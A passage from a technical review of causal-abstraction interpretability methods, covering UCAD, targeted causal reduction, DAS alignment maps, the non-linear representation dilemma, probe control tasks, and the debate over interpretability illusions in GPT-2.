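For X₁ and X₃, this gives 1 AND 1, so there is an arrow. For X₃ and X₄, it gives 0 AND 1, so there isn't. The calculation is ordinary matrix multiplication except that 1 + 1 counts as 1, because two routes from one variable to another still make only one arrow in A. Using a factor doesn't reduce the number of arrows in this small example, but with 30 causes and 30 effects it would replace 900 arrows with 60.

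### Why the factors form a causal abstraction

To see how the factor summarises the low-level model, suppose that

Z = X₁ + X₂, X₃ = 2Z + U₃, X₄ = −Z + U₄

where U₃ and U₄ are outside influences. If X₁ is 3 and X₂ is 1, then Z is 4. Now suppose someone sets X₁ to 5. One way to find the new value of Z is to run the low-level model and add up X₁ and X₂, which gives 6. The other is to make the matching change in the high-level model, where the rule for Z adds the values that X₁ and X₂ would normally take. Replacing the first of these with 5 also gives 6, so the two routes agree, as causal abstraction requires.

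With more factors, the high-level model has an arrow wherever one factor writes to a variable that another factor reads. For example, if a second factor read X₃ and X₄, there would be an arrow from Z to it. Saulus and colleagues go through the factors in causal order to prove that the two routes always agree. A factor with no factor before it works like Z in the example. Each later factor depends only on earlier factors, outside influences and the intervention, so if the routes agree for the earlier factors, they also agree for that one.

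This result is limited because setting X₁ to 5 changes the rule for Z but doesn't fix its value, which can still vary with X₂. Fixing Z would require setting every variable it is computed from, and other factors may be computed from some of the same variables.

### The anchor condition

The matrix A alone doesn't determine the factors. We could replace Z with two factors that both read X₁ and X₂, one writing to X₃ and the other to X₄. The arrows between low-level variables would stay the same, and so would A.

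Saulus and colleagues rule out such alternatives by requiring every factor to have an in-anchor, a low-level variable that only that factor reads, and an out-anchor, a low-level variable that only that factor writes to. The single factor Z meets this condition, but the two factors that replaced it read the same variables and so have no in-anchors. If we instead split Z into one factor that reads X₁ and another that reads X₂, and both write to X₃ and X₄, each has an in-anchor but no out-anchor.

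Under this condition, Q and R are unique except for the order of the factors, because an anchor's row or column in A is a copy of its factor's connections. In the example, the row for X₁ is 0 0 1 1, which marks exactly the variables that Z writes to, and the column for X₃ marks the variables that Z reads. Anchors are also easy to recognise. A variable that several factors read has a row that combines the rows of all their in-anchors, so it has extra 1s. The in-anchors are therefore the variables whose rows do not contain any smaller non-zero row.

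Some graphs have no factors that meet the condition. Suppose there are three causes and three effects, both numbered 1 to 3, and each cause affects every effect except the one with its own number. We could give each cause its own factor or each effect its own factor. Both choices use three factors and reproduce the graph, but the first has no out-anchors and the second has no in-anchors.

Saulus and colleagues consider the condition fairly reasonable for large systems, since each factor needs only one anchor of each kind and nobody has to know which variables are the anchors. They expect some neurons in a large network to contribute to a single concept. But a network could easily violate the condition. In the small network for "p and q", both hidden neurons mix p and q, so neither is an out-anchor for p or q. DAS can deal with this by rotating the activations, whereas UCAD uses the neurons'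 activations without rotating them.

The factors' values are not unique even when the graph is. For example, Z could be the cube of X₁ + X₂, as long as the functions that compute X₃ and X₄ first take the cube root of Z. If the factors depend linearly on their inputs, or the low-level variables depend linearly on the factors, then each factor's values are unique up to scaling and adding a constant.

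### Simulations with known factors

UCAD learns Q, R and the mechanisms together by gradient descent. It tries to predict each low-level variable from the factors that write to it, while requiring a graph with no cycles, anchors for every factor, and few connections. The user has to supply the number of factors.

Saulus and colleagues first tested UCAD on simulated systems that had anchors and a known number of factors. The systems ranged from 16 variables and 3 factors to 128 variables and 8 factors, with 10,000 samples in each dataset. For each setting, they generated five graphs, tried at least 60 training configurations, and kept the best-fitting model for each graph. They then matched the learned factors with the true ones and averaged the correlations between them.

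Across 13 settings in which at least one set of mechanisms was linear, the average correlation was 0.83. Even badly mixed factors would be somewhat correlated with the true ones, so this average needs a baseline. When Saulus and colleagues deliberately mixed the factors with random rotations, the correlation was between 0.58 and 0.70. The best setting in that comparison scored 0.93, well above that range, but the worst scored only 0.73.

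When both sets of mechanisms were non-linear, the average fell to about 0.63. Some drop is expected, because correlation measures only straight-line relationships and the factors could now be relabelled by any invertible function. A measure that allows for curved relationships gave 0.70 with 16 variables and 0.79 with 64, but other measures that should also allow for them gave lower values, and Saulus and colleagues could not explain the difference.

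Most of the training data included interventions, but the interventions may not have been necessary. For linear systems with 64 variables, UCAD scored 0.83 when trained only on observations and 0.81 when trained on both observations and interventions, a difference well within the variation between graphs.

### A network that tests divisibility by six

Saulus and colleagues also applied UCAD to five small networks trained to recognise whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. Each network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and was almost perfectly accurate. A natural algorithm would check whether the last digit is even and whether the sum of the digits is divisible by 3.

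UCAD received the activations of all 96 hidden neurons for 200,000 ordinary inputs. It also received 48,000 examples in which one neuron had been set to a value it took on another input. The table shows how closely the best of the three learned factors matched each concept, averaged over the five networks.

| Concept | Correlation | Measure that allows curved relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
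| Divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2 is strong, but the correlation of 0.37 with divisibility by 6 may add little, because the two properties overlap. Their correlation with each other is about 0.45, so we would expect a factor with a 0.80 correlation with divisibility by 2 to have a correlation of about 0.36 with divisibility by 6. The sum of the digits did hardly better than divisibility by 5, which is irrelevant to the task.

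Saulus and colleagues point out that a poor match could mean the networks use another algorithm, such as a shortcut that works only for numbers up to one million. It could also mean the assumptions don't fit. Every neuron in these networks connects to every neuron in the next layer, so the literal wiring has only two factors, one between each pair of neighbouring hidden layers. These factors don't reveal anything about divisibility. UCAD has to find a simpler graph that approximately predicts the activations, and the uniqueness theorem doesn't guarantee this graph is the right one.

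The scores also show only that a factor's value is associated with a concept. Saulus and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether changing a learned factor changes a network's answers in the expected way.

### Fixing the target in advance

The task becomes easier if someone names the variable to be explained. In *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2023) present targeted causal reduction, a method designed for scientific simulations. It starts with a target Y and looks for a few high-level causes of it. The shape of the graph is fixed, with an arrow from each cause to Y and none between the causes. The method learns how to compute each cause from the low-level variables, how low-level interventions change it, and how strongly it affects Y.

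The method uses shift interventions, which add an amount to a variable without cutting it off from its usual causes. This lets experimenters change many variables at once without one change blocking the effect of another. In the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄, fixing X₃ at a constant would prevent any change to X₁ from reaching X₄. If the experimenters instead shift X₁ and X₃, both changes reach X₄.

Suppose each variable in this chain equals the previous one plus some noise, and the target is X₄. The method learns one cause, Z, with two sets of weights for X₁, X₂ and X₃:

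value of Z = 0·X₁ + 0·X₂ + 1·X₃

shift in Z = 1·i₁ + 1·i₂ + 1·i₃

where i₁, i₂ and i₃ are the amounts added to the three variables. Z is simply X₃, because everything that affects X₄ goes through it. But shifts to X₁ and X₂ also count, because they change X₃. If an experimenter adds 2 to X₁ and subtracts 1 from X₂, both Z and X₄ rise by 1.

For linear systems with Gaussian noise, Kekić and colleagues prove that this single-cause summary is unique up to scaling if the target doesn't affect its causes and the experiments shift all the candidate variables in enough different ways. The training loss measures how much the high-level model's probabilities for Z and Y differ from the simulation's, averaged over many interventions.

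They tested the method on two physical simulations. In one, a ball with friction rolls in a landscape with two valleys and ends up in the left or the right one. The learned cause gave the most weight to the ball's position and velocity around the time it either crossed the hump between them or failed to. The ball's position just before the end would have predicted the outcome better, but pushing the ball at that point would have had little effect on the outcome.

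The other simulation had four masses connected by springs, and the target was the speed of their centre of mass in a diagonal direction. The method found two causes, which matched the horizontal and vertical motion of the whole system, and weighted shifts to each mass in proportion to how heavy it was. This agrees with the physics. However, the method can use only linear summaries, and it needs many simulation runs with interventions.

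If someone applied it to a neural network with the answer as the target, it might have the same problem as causal feature learning. In the chain, the value of Z depends only on the last variable before the target, so the summary omits the earlier steps.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Without a target, there are usually many valid summaries. A high-level model with one variable that never changes is consistent with every experiment, because it never makes a wrong prediction. The complete low-level model is too, but it simplifies nothing.

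Different useful summaries can also fit the data equally well. If experimenters shift only X₁ in the chain, then X₁ → X₄, X₂ → X₄ and X₃ → X₄ all predict the right changes to X₄, and more data from the same experiments would not distinguish them. Shifting X₂ and X₃ too would rule out two of these three models, but the model that keeps all four variables would still fit. A later section counts the rival explanations for one trained network.

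Zhu, Mejia and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstraction*, therefore add a second criterion to the requirement that the two levels be consistent under interventions. They prefer the summary that captures the most variation in the low-level variables, much as principal component analysis does. This eliminates the variable that never changes. In their experiments, the preferred summary depended on the strengths of the causal links. Saulus and colleagues note that this approach assumes linear models, linear summaries and shift interventions, and that each low-level variable can belong to only one high-level variable. The second criterion also treats variation as a measure of importance, although a network's activations can vary a lot in directions that barely affect its answers.

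The table compares what each method needs and where researchers have tested it.

| Method | What someone must choose or assume | Data it needs | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal feature learning | Which measurements are causes and which are effects; a finite set of values | Experiments, or observations plus one experiment per observed class | Simple images, handwritten digits and 100 simulated neurons |
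| UCAD | The number of factors; anchors for each one | Measurements of all low-level variables, with or without interventions | Up to 128 simulated variables; networks with 96 hidden neurons |
| Zhu and colleagues | Linear models; a preference for summaries that capture variation | Shift interventions | Causal models with different link strengths |
| Targeted causal reduction | The target; linear summaries | Many simulation runs with shift interventions | Small linear models, a rolling ball and four connected masses |

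All of these tests are on a much smaller scale than a language model such as Alpaca, which has thousands of activations per token in every layer.

The best summary depends partly on what someone wants to explain, so a larger dataset would not remove the need for the second column. In the spring simulation, the motion of the centre of mass is the right summary for the speed of the whole system, but it would be useless if the target were the distance between two of the masses, because moving the whole system doesn't change that distance.

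## Choosing how flexible the alignment map may be

After choosing a high-level model, a researcher must still decide how freely the alignment map may transform the network's activations. DAS and most of its successors allow only rotations. Sutter and colleagues considered maps that can be any invertible function. They proved that if a network solves a task and a few other conditions hold, then for any algorithm that solves the same task, some invertible map gives an IIA of 100%. They use "algorithm" to mean a high-level model with its own intermediate variables and rules.

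If the alignment map is unrestricted, a perfect IIA is not evidence that a network uses one algorithm rather than another, because every competing algorithm could score just as well.

### The proof on four inputs

The small network that computes "p and q" shows how such a map works. An odd algorithm for the same task first computes V, which is true when p and q are equal, and then answers true if V is true and p is 1. The algorithm gives the right answer on all four inputs, but the network's two hidden neurons hold only p and q, rotated by 20 degrees, and never compare them.

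The four inputs produce four different pairs of activations. An invertible function can give each pair any new coordinates, as long as no two pairs get the same ones. Here, each pair gets its own number as both coordinates.

| Input [p, q] | H₁ | H₂ | New coordinates | V (p equals q) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 0 | 0 | (1, 1) | true | false |
| [0, 1] | −0.342 | 0.940 | (2, 2) | false | false |
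| [1, 0] | 0.940 | 0.342 | (3, 3) | false | false |
| [1, 1] | 0.598 | 1.282 | (4, 4) | true | true |

The first new coordinate stands for V. To swap V, the researcher copies this coordinate from the source and keeps the second one from the base. With base [1, 0] and source [0, 0], the result is (1, 3). V is true for the source and p is 1 in the base, so the counterfactual label is true.

None of the four inputs produces (1, 3) by itself, so whoever builds the map can choose which activations (1, 3) stands for. They pick a pair that makes the network answer true, such as H₁ = 1 and H₂ = 1, which gives an output of 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2. If the source is [0, 1] instead, V is false and the swap produces (2, 3), which they make stand for a pair that gives false, such as H₁ = 0.5 and H₂ = 0.5.

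Twelve of the 16 combinations of base and source involve two different inputs. Three of these need activations that give true, and nine need activations that give false. There are infinitely many of both kinds, so each combination can have its own activations, which keeps the map invertible. In the other four, the base and source are the same, so the swap changes nothing and the network's own answer is right. The IIA is therefore 100%.

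The map works as a lookup table. The first coordinate identifies the source, the second identifies the base, and the map supplies activations that produce the algorithm's answer for that combination. The same coordinates would work for any other algorithm if the map supplied different activations for the 12 new combinations.

A rotation can't do this. For base [1, 0] and source [0, 0], the label is true, but swapping one rotated coordinate gives an output of at most about −0.45 at any angle. Swapping both coordinates gives the source's output, which is false.

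The full proof extends the lookup table to infinitely many inputs. All possible texts can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and so can all the combinations that swaps produce. But there are too many activations that give a particular answer to number them all. A network's output changes continuously, so if one activation clearly gives an answer, everything in a small region around it does too, and that region contains more points than any numbered list. There are therefore always unused activations for the map to assign.

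An algorithm's variables may also be in several layers, so Sutter and colleagues build the map one layer at a time. In each layer, they leave at least one coordinate out of every swap. This coordinate preserves the values of the algorithm's earlier variables, including any that a swap has changed, and the map for the next layer can use it to look up the right response.

### The five assumptions

The theorem needs five assumptions, some more realistic than others.

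1. **The possible inputs can be numbered.** This is true of text, and of digital images, because each pixel has a limited number of values. It isn't true of tasks whose inputs can be any real numbers, such as the objects in hierarchical equality.

2. **Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.** Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds with probability 1 for transformers, the usual architecture of language models, when their weights are random and the arithmetic is exact. Two inputs could produce the same activations only if a random weight happened to equal one exact value. Training could still make a network merge inputs. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers contain many operations that can lose information, but still counts language models as invertible when only real inputs matter. *Language Models are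 Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) takes the same position in its title.

3. **In every layer, some activation would make the network give each possible answer.** A language model may be unable to make certain words its top choice, because its last layer has far fewer dimensions than there are words. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) shows that some two-layer networks can't produce every possible output vector, but the theorem requires only that every answer can come out on top.

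4. **The network is large enough for the algorithm.** It needs enough layers to compute the variables in order and a spare coordinate in each layer. Modern networks easily satisfy this for the small algorithms that researchers propose.

5. **The network solves the task on every input.** Real networks rarely do. Alpaca, for example, got 15% of the price problems wrong.

The fifth assumption offers limited protection. In the example with four inputs, the network's own answers mattered only when the base and source were the same. The map determined the answer for every other pair. If a test always pairs two different inputs, a network that fails the task could still get a perfect score.

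### Three kinds of map on hierarchical equality

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but gradient descent might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the hierarchical equality experiment with three kinds of map: the identity map, a linear map of the kind DAS uses, and a non-linear map, which was a reversible residual network (RevNet). With the identity map, a search added one neuron at a time to each variable.

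Each layer of a RevNet splits its input into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and computes

y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)

y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁)

F and G can be ordinary neural networks. Subtracting G(y₁) from y₂ recovers x₂, and subtracting F(x₂) from y₁ then recovers x₁, so the layer is invertible even if F and G are not. Adding layers or making F and G wider lets the map represent more complicated functions.

The network under study had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and was more than 99% accurate. Sutter and colleagues trained each map on 1.28 million swaps, tested it on 10,000 new ones, and reported the best of ten runs. The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, IIA for the two equality variables dropped sharply in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, IIA was nearly perfect in all three hidden layers.

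Given the RevNet result, the drop may not show where the network stops keeping the two comparisons separate. Either the third layer still holds both comparisons in a form that a linear map cannot isolate, or the RevNet is recomputing them from the remaining information about the inputs.

Untrained networks give a reason to suspect the second. When Sutter and colleagues applied their most flexible map to the first layer of a network with random weights, IIA was still over 80%, although such a network has learned nothing about equality. As training progressed, simpler maps gradually reached higher scores. Wu and colleagues had already shown on a random LLaMA network that rotations can find accidental structure, but their map had thousands of activations to work with, compared with 16 here.

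### Why one algorithm still failed

The algorithm that stores the first object's identity scored about 50%, or chance level, with all three kinds of map. The theorem seems to predict a perfect score, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the reason for the discrepancy.

They first measured IIA on the training swaps, where the map didn't have to generalise. IIA never rose above 0.55 with 1.28 million training swaps, but was over 0.99 with only 1,000. They concluded that a suitable map probably exists, but that their RevNet was too small to represent it for more than a limited number of swaps.

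They then measured IIA on the swaps used for training, where the map didn't have to generalise. IIA never rose above 0.55 with 1.28 million training swaps, but it was over 0.99 with only 1,000. They concluded that a suitable map probably exists, but that their RevNet was too small to represent it for more than a limited number of swaps.

Distances between activations suggest why the map would have to be so complicated. Sutter and colleagues compared 10,000 inputs with the full set and recorded the smallest distance.

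| Where they measured | Any two inputs | Two inputs that differ in E₁ or E₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.085 | 0.16 |
| First hidden layer | 0.00057 | 0.011 |
| Second hidden layer | 0.00045 | 0.012 |
| Third hidden layer | 0.00033 | 0.015 |

In the third layer, the closest pair of activations was about 45 times closer together than the closest pair that differed in an equality variable. The network gives nearly identical activations to some inputs that have the same equalities but contain different objects. A map that recovers the first object must separate these activations, which requires a very intricate function.

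This supports a weaker version of Geiger and colleagues' earlier conclusion that the network encodes equality rather than the objects themselves. In the weaker version, the objects' identities are hard to recover rather than absent. The failure therefore depended on the size of the RevNet, and a larger one might have succeeded.

### Language models that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using texts like the earlier one about Mary and John. If a text introduces Juana and then Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", the right answer is Juana.

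The proposed algorithm has one true-or-false variable, which records whether the giver is the first person named in the text. If so, the answer is the second name, and otherwise it is the first. In the example, the variable is false, so copying in "true" from another text should change the answer from Juana to Kristi. The researchers trained each map on a million swaps in the model's middle layer and assigned half of the coordinates to the variable.

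Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But with an eight-layer RevNet, IIA was perfect for models of all four sizes before training, when their weights were random. After training, IIA was somewhat lower for the two smaller models. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' activations may come to point in similar directions late in training, which would make the necessary information harder for the map to use.

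The largest model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, and the researchers compared maps at different points in its training:

- The eight-layer RevNet had a nearly perfect IIA throughout.
- The four-layer RevNet did almost as well, apart from a dip around step 1,000. At that stage the model may have been relying mainly on how common each word is and ignoring the context.
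- RevNets with one or two layers became perfect only later in training.
- The linear map improved roughly in step with the model's own accuracy and came close to a perfect score only at the end.

The test texts were new, but their names also appeared in the training texts. When Sutter and colleagues tested with names that were not in the training texts, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained model. For the trained model, the RevNet was still perfect and the linear map still did fairly well. The earlier map for the untrained model had probably learned to make the network output particular names, which would not help with new ones. A later section considers how far generalisation can show whether a variable is real.

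A failed search with a flexible map is hard to interpret too. In one run, the loss stayed flat for thousands of steps before suddenly dropping, so stopping early would have given the wrong result. When the researchers repeated the experiment on five versions of the largest model, trained from different random seeds, they found no working map for one version that had learned the task. They suspect they had not trained the map well enough.

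### Networks with a known algorithm

In all these experiments, nobody knew for certain which algorithm the trained network used. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained networks to use a particular one. Their task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is true if the first and second pairs both match or the second and third pairs both match.

One algorithm, which Sutter and colleagues call And-Or-And, follows this wording. It has a variable for "the first and second pairs match" and another for "the second and third pairs match", and returns true if either holds. The other, And-Or, has a variable for "the second pair matches" and another for "the first or third pair matches", and returns true if both hold. The two algorithms always return the same answer, but they predict different results for swaps.

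The researchers used interchange intervention training so that swapping chosen neurons would have the effects one algorithm predicts. They then froze the network and tested both algorithms on it. The table gives the approximate IIA at the network's second layer, where they had trained it to store the variables.

| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Map | IIA for And-Or-And | IIA for And-Or |
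|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | Identity or linear | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| And-Or-And | RevNet | Nearly 1.00 | Nearly 1.00 |
| And-Or | Identity or linear | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| And-Or | RevNet | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The simpler maps correctly identified the algorithm in both networks, while the RevNet could not distinguish between the two networks. This is the clearest evidence that a flexible map can hide a real difference. However, the test favours the simpler maps because training had put the variables in separate neurons. A network that isn't trained to do this may not separate them as cleanly.

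### What each kind of map can get wrong

A linear alignment map may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, but a sufficiently flexible map may find variables that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma.

Suppose a layer has two coordinates, one holding p and the other holding r, which is 1 if p equals q and 0 otherwise. Later layers can recover q, which equals p when r is 1 and the opposite of p when r is 0. To change q from 0 to 1 without changing p, a researcher must raise r if p is 1 and lower it if p is 0. A linear swap can't make the direction of the change depend on p, so no rotation isolates q. A non-linear map could calculate q from p and r and give it its own coordinate.

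Whether q is a variable in the network or a product of this map depends on the later layers. If they recover q and use it, the linear analysis missed a real variable. If they use only r, the non-linear map has added a step that the network never performs. The same question arises for BERT's ninth layer, which stored two words from which later layers could work out whether one entails the other. A flexible map could do that comparison itself, making it look as if BERT had already computed the result.

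Linear maps can handle some curved encodings. If a network arranges the days of the week in a circle, a rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle, and an intervention can then swap both of the plane's coordinates together. Linear maps have trouble when two variables share the same directions and have to change independently.

A low score under a linear map is therefore ambiguous, as it was for the carry in two-digit addition. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gives a more extreme example, using Boundless DAS to look for the digit carried into a column in two versions of a language model that solve four-digit problems. On new problems, the swap produced the exact counterfactual answer only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. The models may have no separate carry variable, may encode it non-linearly,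 or may keep it somewhere the search did not cover. Trying a RevNet next would not show which explanation is right, because it might succeed in any of these cases.

Improvements from non-linear methods, such as those in the BlackboxNLP competition, are ambiguous in the same way. A higher score could mean that the method found variables that DAS had missed, or that the method did more of the computation itself.

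Philosophers have long debated a similar problem under the name of triviality arguments, which conclude that almost any physical system implements almost any computation if implementation is defined loosely enough. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that philosophers had presumed that stricter requirements, such as matching causes and counterfactuals, would avoid this conclusion. Causal abstraction includes such requirements, yet the theorem implies that with no limit on the translation, "every neural network implements every algorithm". A further restriction must therefore come from outside the definition, for example from an account of how the network represents information.

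### The same dispute about probes

Researchers faced a similar choice with probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A simple probe may miss information that is present, while a complex one may learn the task itself, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence about the network. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey by Yonatan Belinkov, describes several proposed remedies.

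John Hewitt and Percy Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), proposed testing each probe on a task with arbitrary answers as well. They gave every word a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. They defined selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

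A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task has a selectivity of 5 points. Another that scores 93% and 70% has a selectivity of 23 points, so its accuracy on the real task is better evidence about the network, even though it is slightly lower. Hewitt and Liang found that the usual precautions against overfitting were not enough to make a probe selective. For parts of speech, they improved selectivity by making the probe compress the activations into 10 dimensions.

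In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Elena Voita and Ivan Titov instead measured how many bits it would take to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender can transmit a probe that predicts the labels, but the total then includes the bits needed to describe the probe and correct its mistakes. A more complex probe therefore lowers the total only if it saves more bits on corrections than it adds to the description. Unlike accuracy, this measure was stable across ten probe settings.

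In *Pareto Probing* (2020), Tiago Pimentel and his colleagues proposed reporting the whole trade-off between a probe's complexity and its accuracy. They keep every probe for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Researchers can then compare two networks at every level of complexity. The paper also proposed a single score for the whole curve, but it requires choosing an upper limit on complexity.

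None of these proposals ended the dispute. Belinkov notes that patterns in accuracy may reverse when researchers measure selectivity instead. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) shows that scores from control tasks and one version of description length have the same kind of statistical error bounds as accuracy, so researchers still need enough data.

### Applying the remedies to alignment maps

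All three ideas have counterparts for alignment maps. The closest equivalent of a control task is to train the same kind of map on an untrained network. On hierarchical equality, a RevNet scored nearly 100% on the first layer of the trained network and over 80% on the first layer of a random network, a difference of less than 20 points. Geiger and colleagues found that rotations scored at chance on small random networks, so their difference was about 50 points. By this measure, the rotation result is much better evidence.

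However, the outcome depends on the test data. For Pythia, the RevNet's selectivity would be zero on familiar names, because it scored perfectly both before and after Pythia was trained. It would be high on new names, because the map for the untrained model no longer worked.

The eight-layer RevNet gave the same result throughout Pythia's training, but a one-layer RevNet eventually became sufficient, so training had made the variable easier to isolate. Testing only the eight-layer map would not have revealed this change. Researchers could report the simplest map that reaches a given IIA for each network, trained and untrained, rather than one score from one map.

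This still requires a way to measure complexity. The number of layers is a rough guide for RevNets of the same width, but it can't be used to compare them with rotations. Description length would allow that comparison, although the result would depend on the encoding chosen for each map. Even with an agreed measure, researchers would still have to decide how much complexity is too much.

Sutter and colleagues say they have no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be. The linear map's score closely followed Pythia's accuracy, which inclines them to think that the model encodes the variable linearly, but they say they cannot justify this intuition formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it too may have partly learned the task. They recommend a linear map when there is independent reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant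 variables linearly, and otherwise an explicit trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

Linear maps remain common. For example, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* considers only linear maps, but allows any invertible matrix. Such a matrix can stretch and skew the activations as well as rotate them. Restricting the map to be linear prevents it from acting as an arbitrary lookup table, but even rotations can produce false variables, as the next section explains.

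## Spurious variables that linear maps can find

Even a linear map can combine two directions that are unrelated in the network's own computation. If activations along one direction differ between inputs and the other direction affects the output, swapping activations between inputs along the combined direction can change the answer just as a high-level model predicts, even though the network may never compute its answer this way on ordinary inputs.

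### A working direction made from two useless ones

When a variable gets only one coordinate, a DAS swap moves the base activation along a single direction v of length 1:

h* = h(b) + ( v · ( h(s) − h(b) ) ) v

The number in the outer brackets measures how much the source and base differ along v. The swap can change the answer only if this number isn't zero and moving along v affects the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that v can get these two properties from two different directions, and called the result an interpretability illusion.

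Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The unit h₁ is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. The unit h₂ is dormant, because it could change the output but is 0 for every input. Only h₃ carries x to the output. The table shows swaps with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5.

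| What the swap copies | Hidden units after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the source and base differ by 4 in h₁, and the swap raises h₁ and h₂ by 2 each. Since h₂ counts double, the output rises by 4. Judged only by the output, this direction is as good as h₃, although copying both h₁ and h₂ does not change the output.

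### The illusion in GPT-2

Such directions are likely to exist in a language model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that expand the activations into a larger set of neurons and then compress them again. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP expands 768 numbers into 3,072 and compresses these back to 768. The compression therefore has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, along which changes to the neurons' activations have no effect on the MLP's output.

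Makelov and colleagues used the task about Mary and John, in which GPT-2 has to output the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 represents whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to this. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Each swap used two sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and was meant to make GPT-2 output the wrong name.

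The table shows the results for new names and sentence templates. "Preference removed" is the average percentage by which the swap reduced GPT-2's preference for the right name, measured in raw output scores. Above 100%, the wrong name usually scores higher than the right one.

| What the swap copies | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
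| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The residual stream has no null space shared by all later layers, so for the last row Makelov and colleagues used the directions not read by three attention heads known to be important for this task. Removing the part in those directions made little difference. In the MLP, removing the null-space part eliminated most of the effect, although that part has no effect by itself. Copying the whole MLP activation even slightly increased GPT-2's confidence in the right name.

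They could also find an MLP direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This makes it hard to believe that the direction reveals something the MLP has learned. They consider the residual stream safer because everything that passes to later layers at that token position must go through it, whereas information can bypass an MLP.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the researchers behind DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations vary with the input in whatever directions the earlier layers produce, and that there is no reason to expect these directions to avoid the next layer's null space. A faithful encoding may therefore lie partly there, and a test that penalises this will reject good explanations.

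They demonstrate this on the copying network, whose null space includes the direction (0, −1, 2) because lowering h₂ by 1 and raising h₃ by 2 leaves the output unchanged. The direction of h₃, which both sides accept as genuine, has a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with this remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect, so by this test h₃ would be an illusion too.

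However, this figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and Wu and colleagues note that the code from Makelov and colleagues does rescale the remainder. With a length of 1, the remainder is about (0, 0.89, 0.45), the hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5, the full effect. This is the opposite of what Wu and colleagues say, which is that rescaling would make the apparent illusion even larger.

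Their broader point still holds after this correction, because the test can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network. With rescaling, the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ also keeps its full effect. Without rescaling, it keeps 40%, twice as much as h₃. The null-space test was much more informative in GPT-2, where removing the null-space part had very different effects in the MLP and the residual stream.

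Wu and colleagues also criticise the evidence from GPT-2, where the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. When they repeated the experiment, they got an IIA of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They add that the percentage of preference removed can be misleading. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes half of the preference without changing any answer.

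That example is unrepresentative, since GPT-2 favours the right name by about 33 to 1 on average. Removing 46.7% of that preference would reduce the odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that a shift of this size matters because several components usually contribute to the same signal, and three like this one would reliably change the answer. Still, relying on IIA would not have misled a researcher here.

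Makelov and colleagues also found directions in the larger GPT-2 XL that reliably changed the facts the model gave, such as making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect again disappeared when they removed the null-space part of the direction. But they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction supports only the uninteresting high-level model "return the source's answer", and would probably not work for any other fact.

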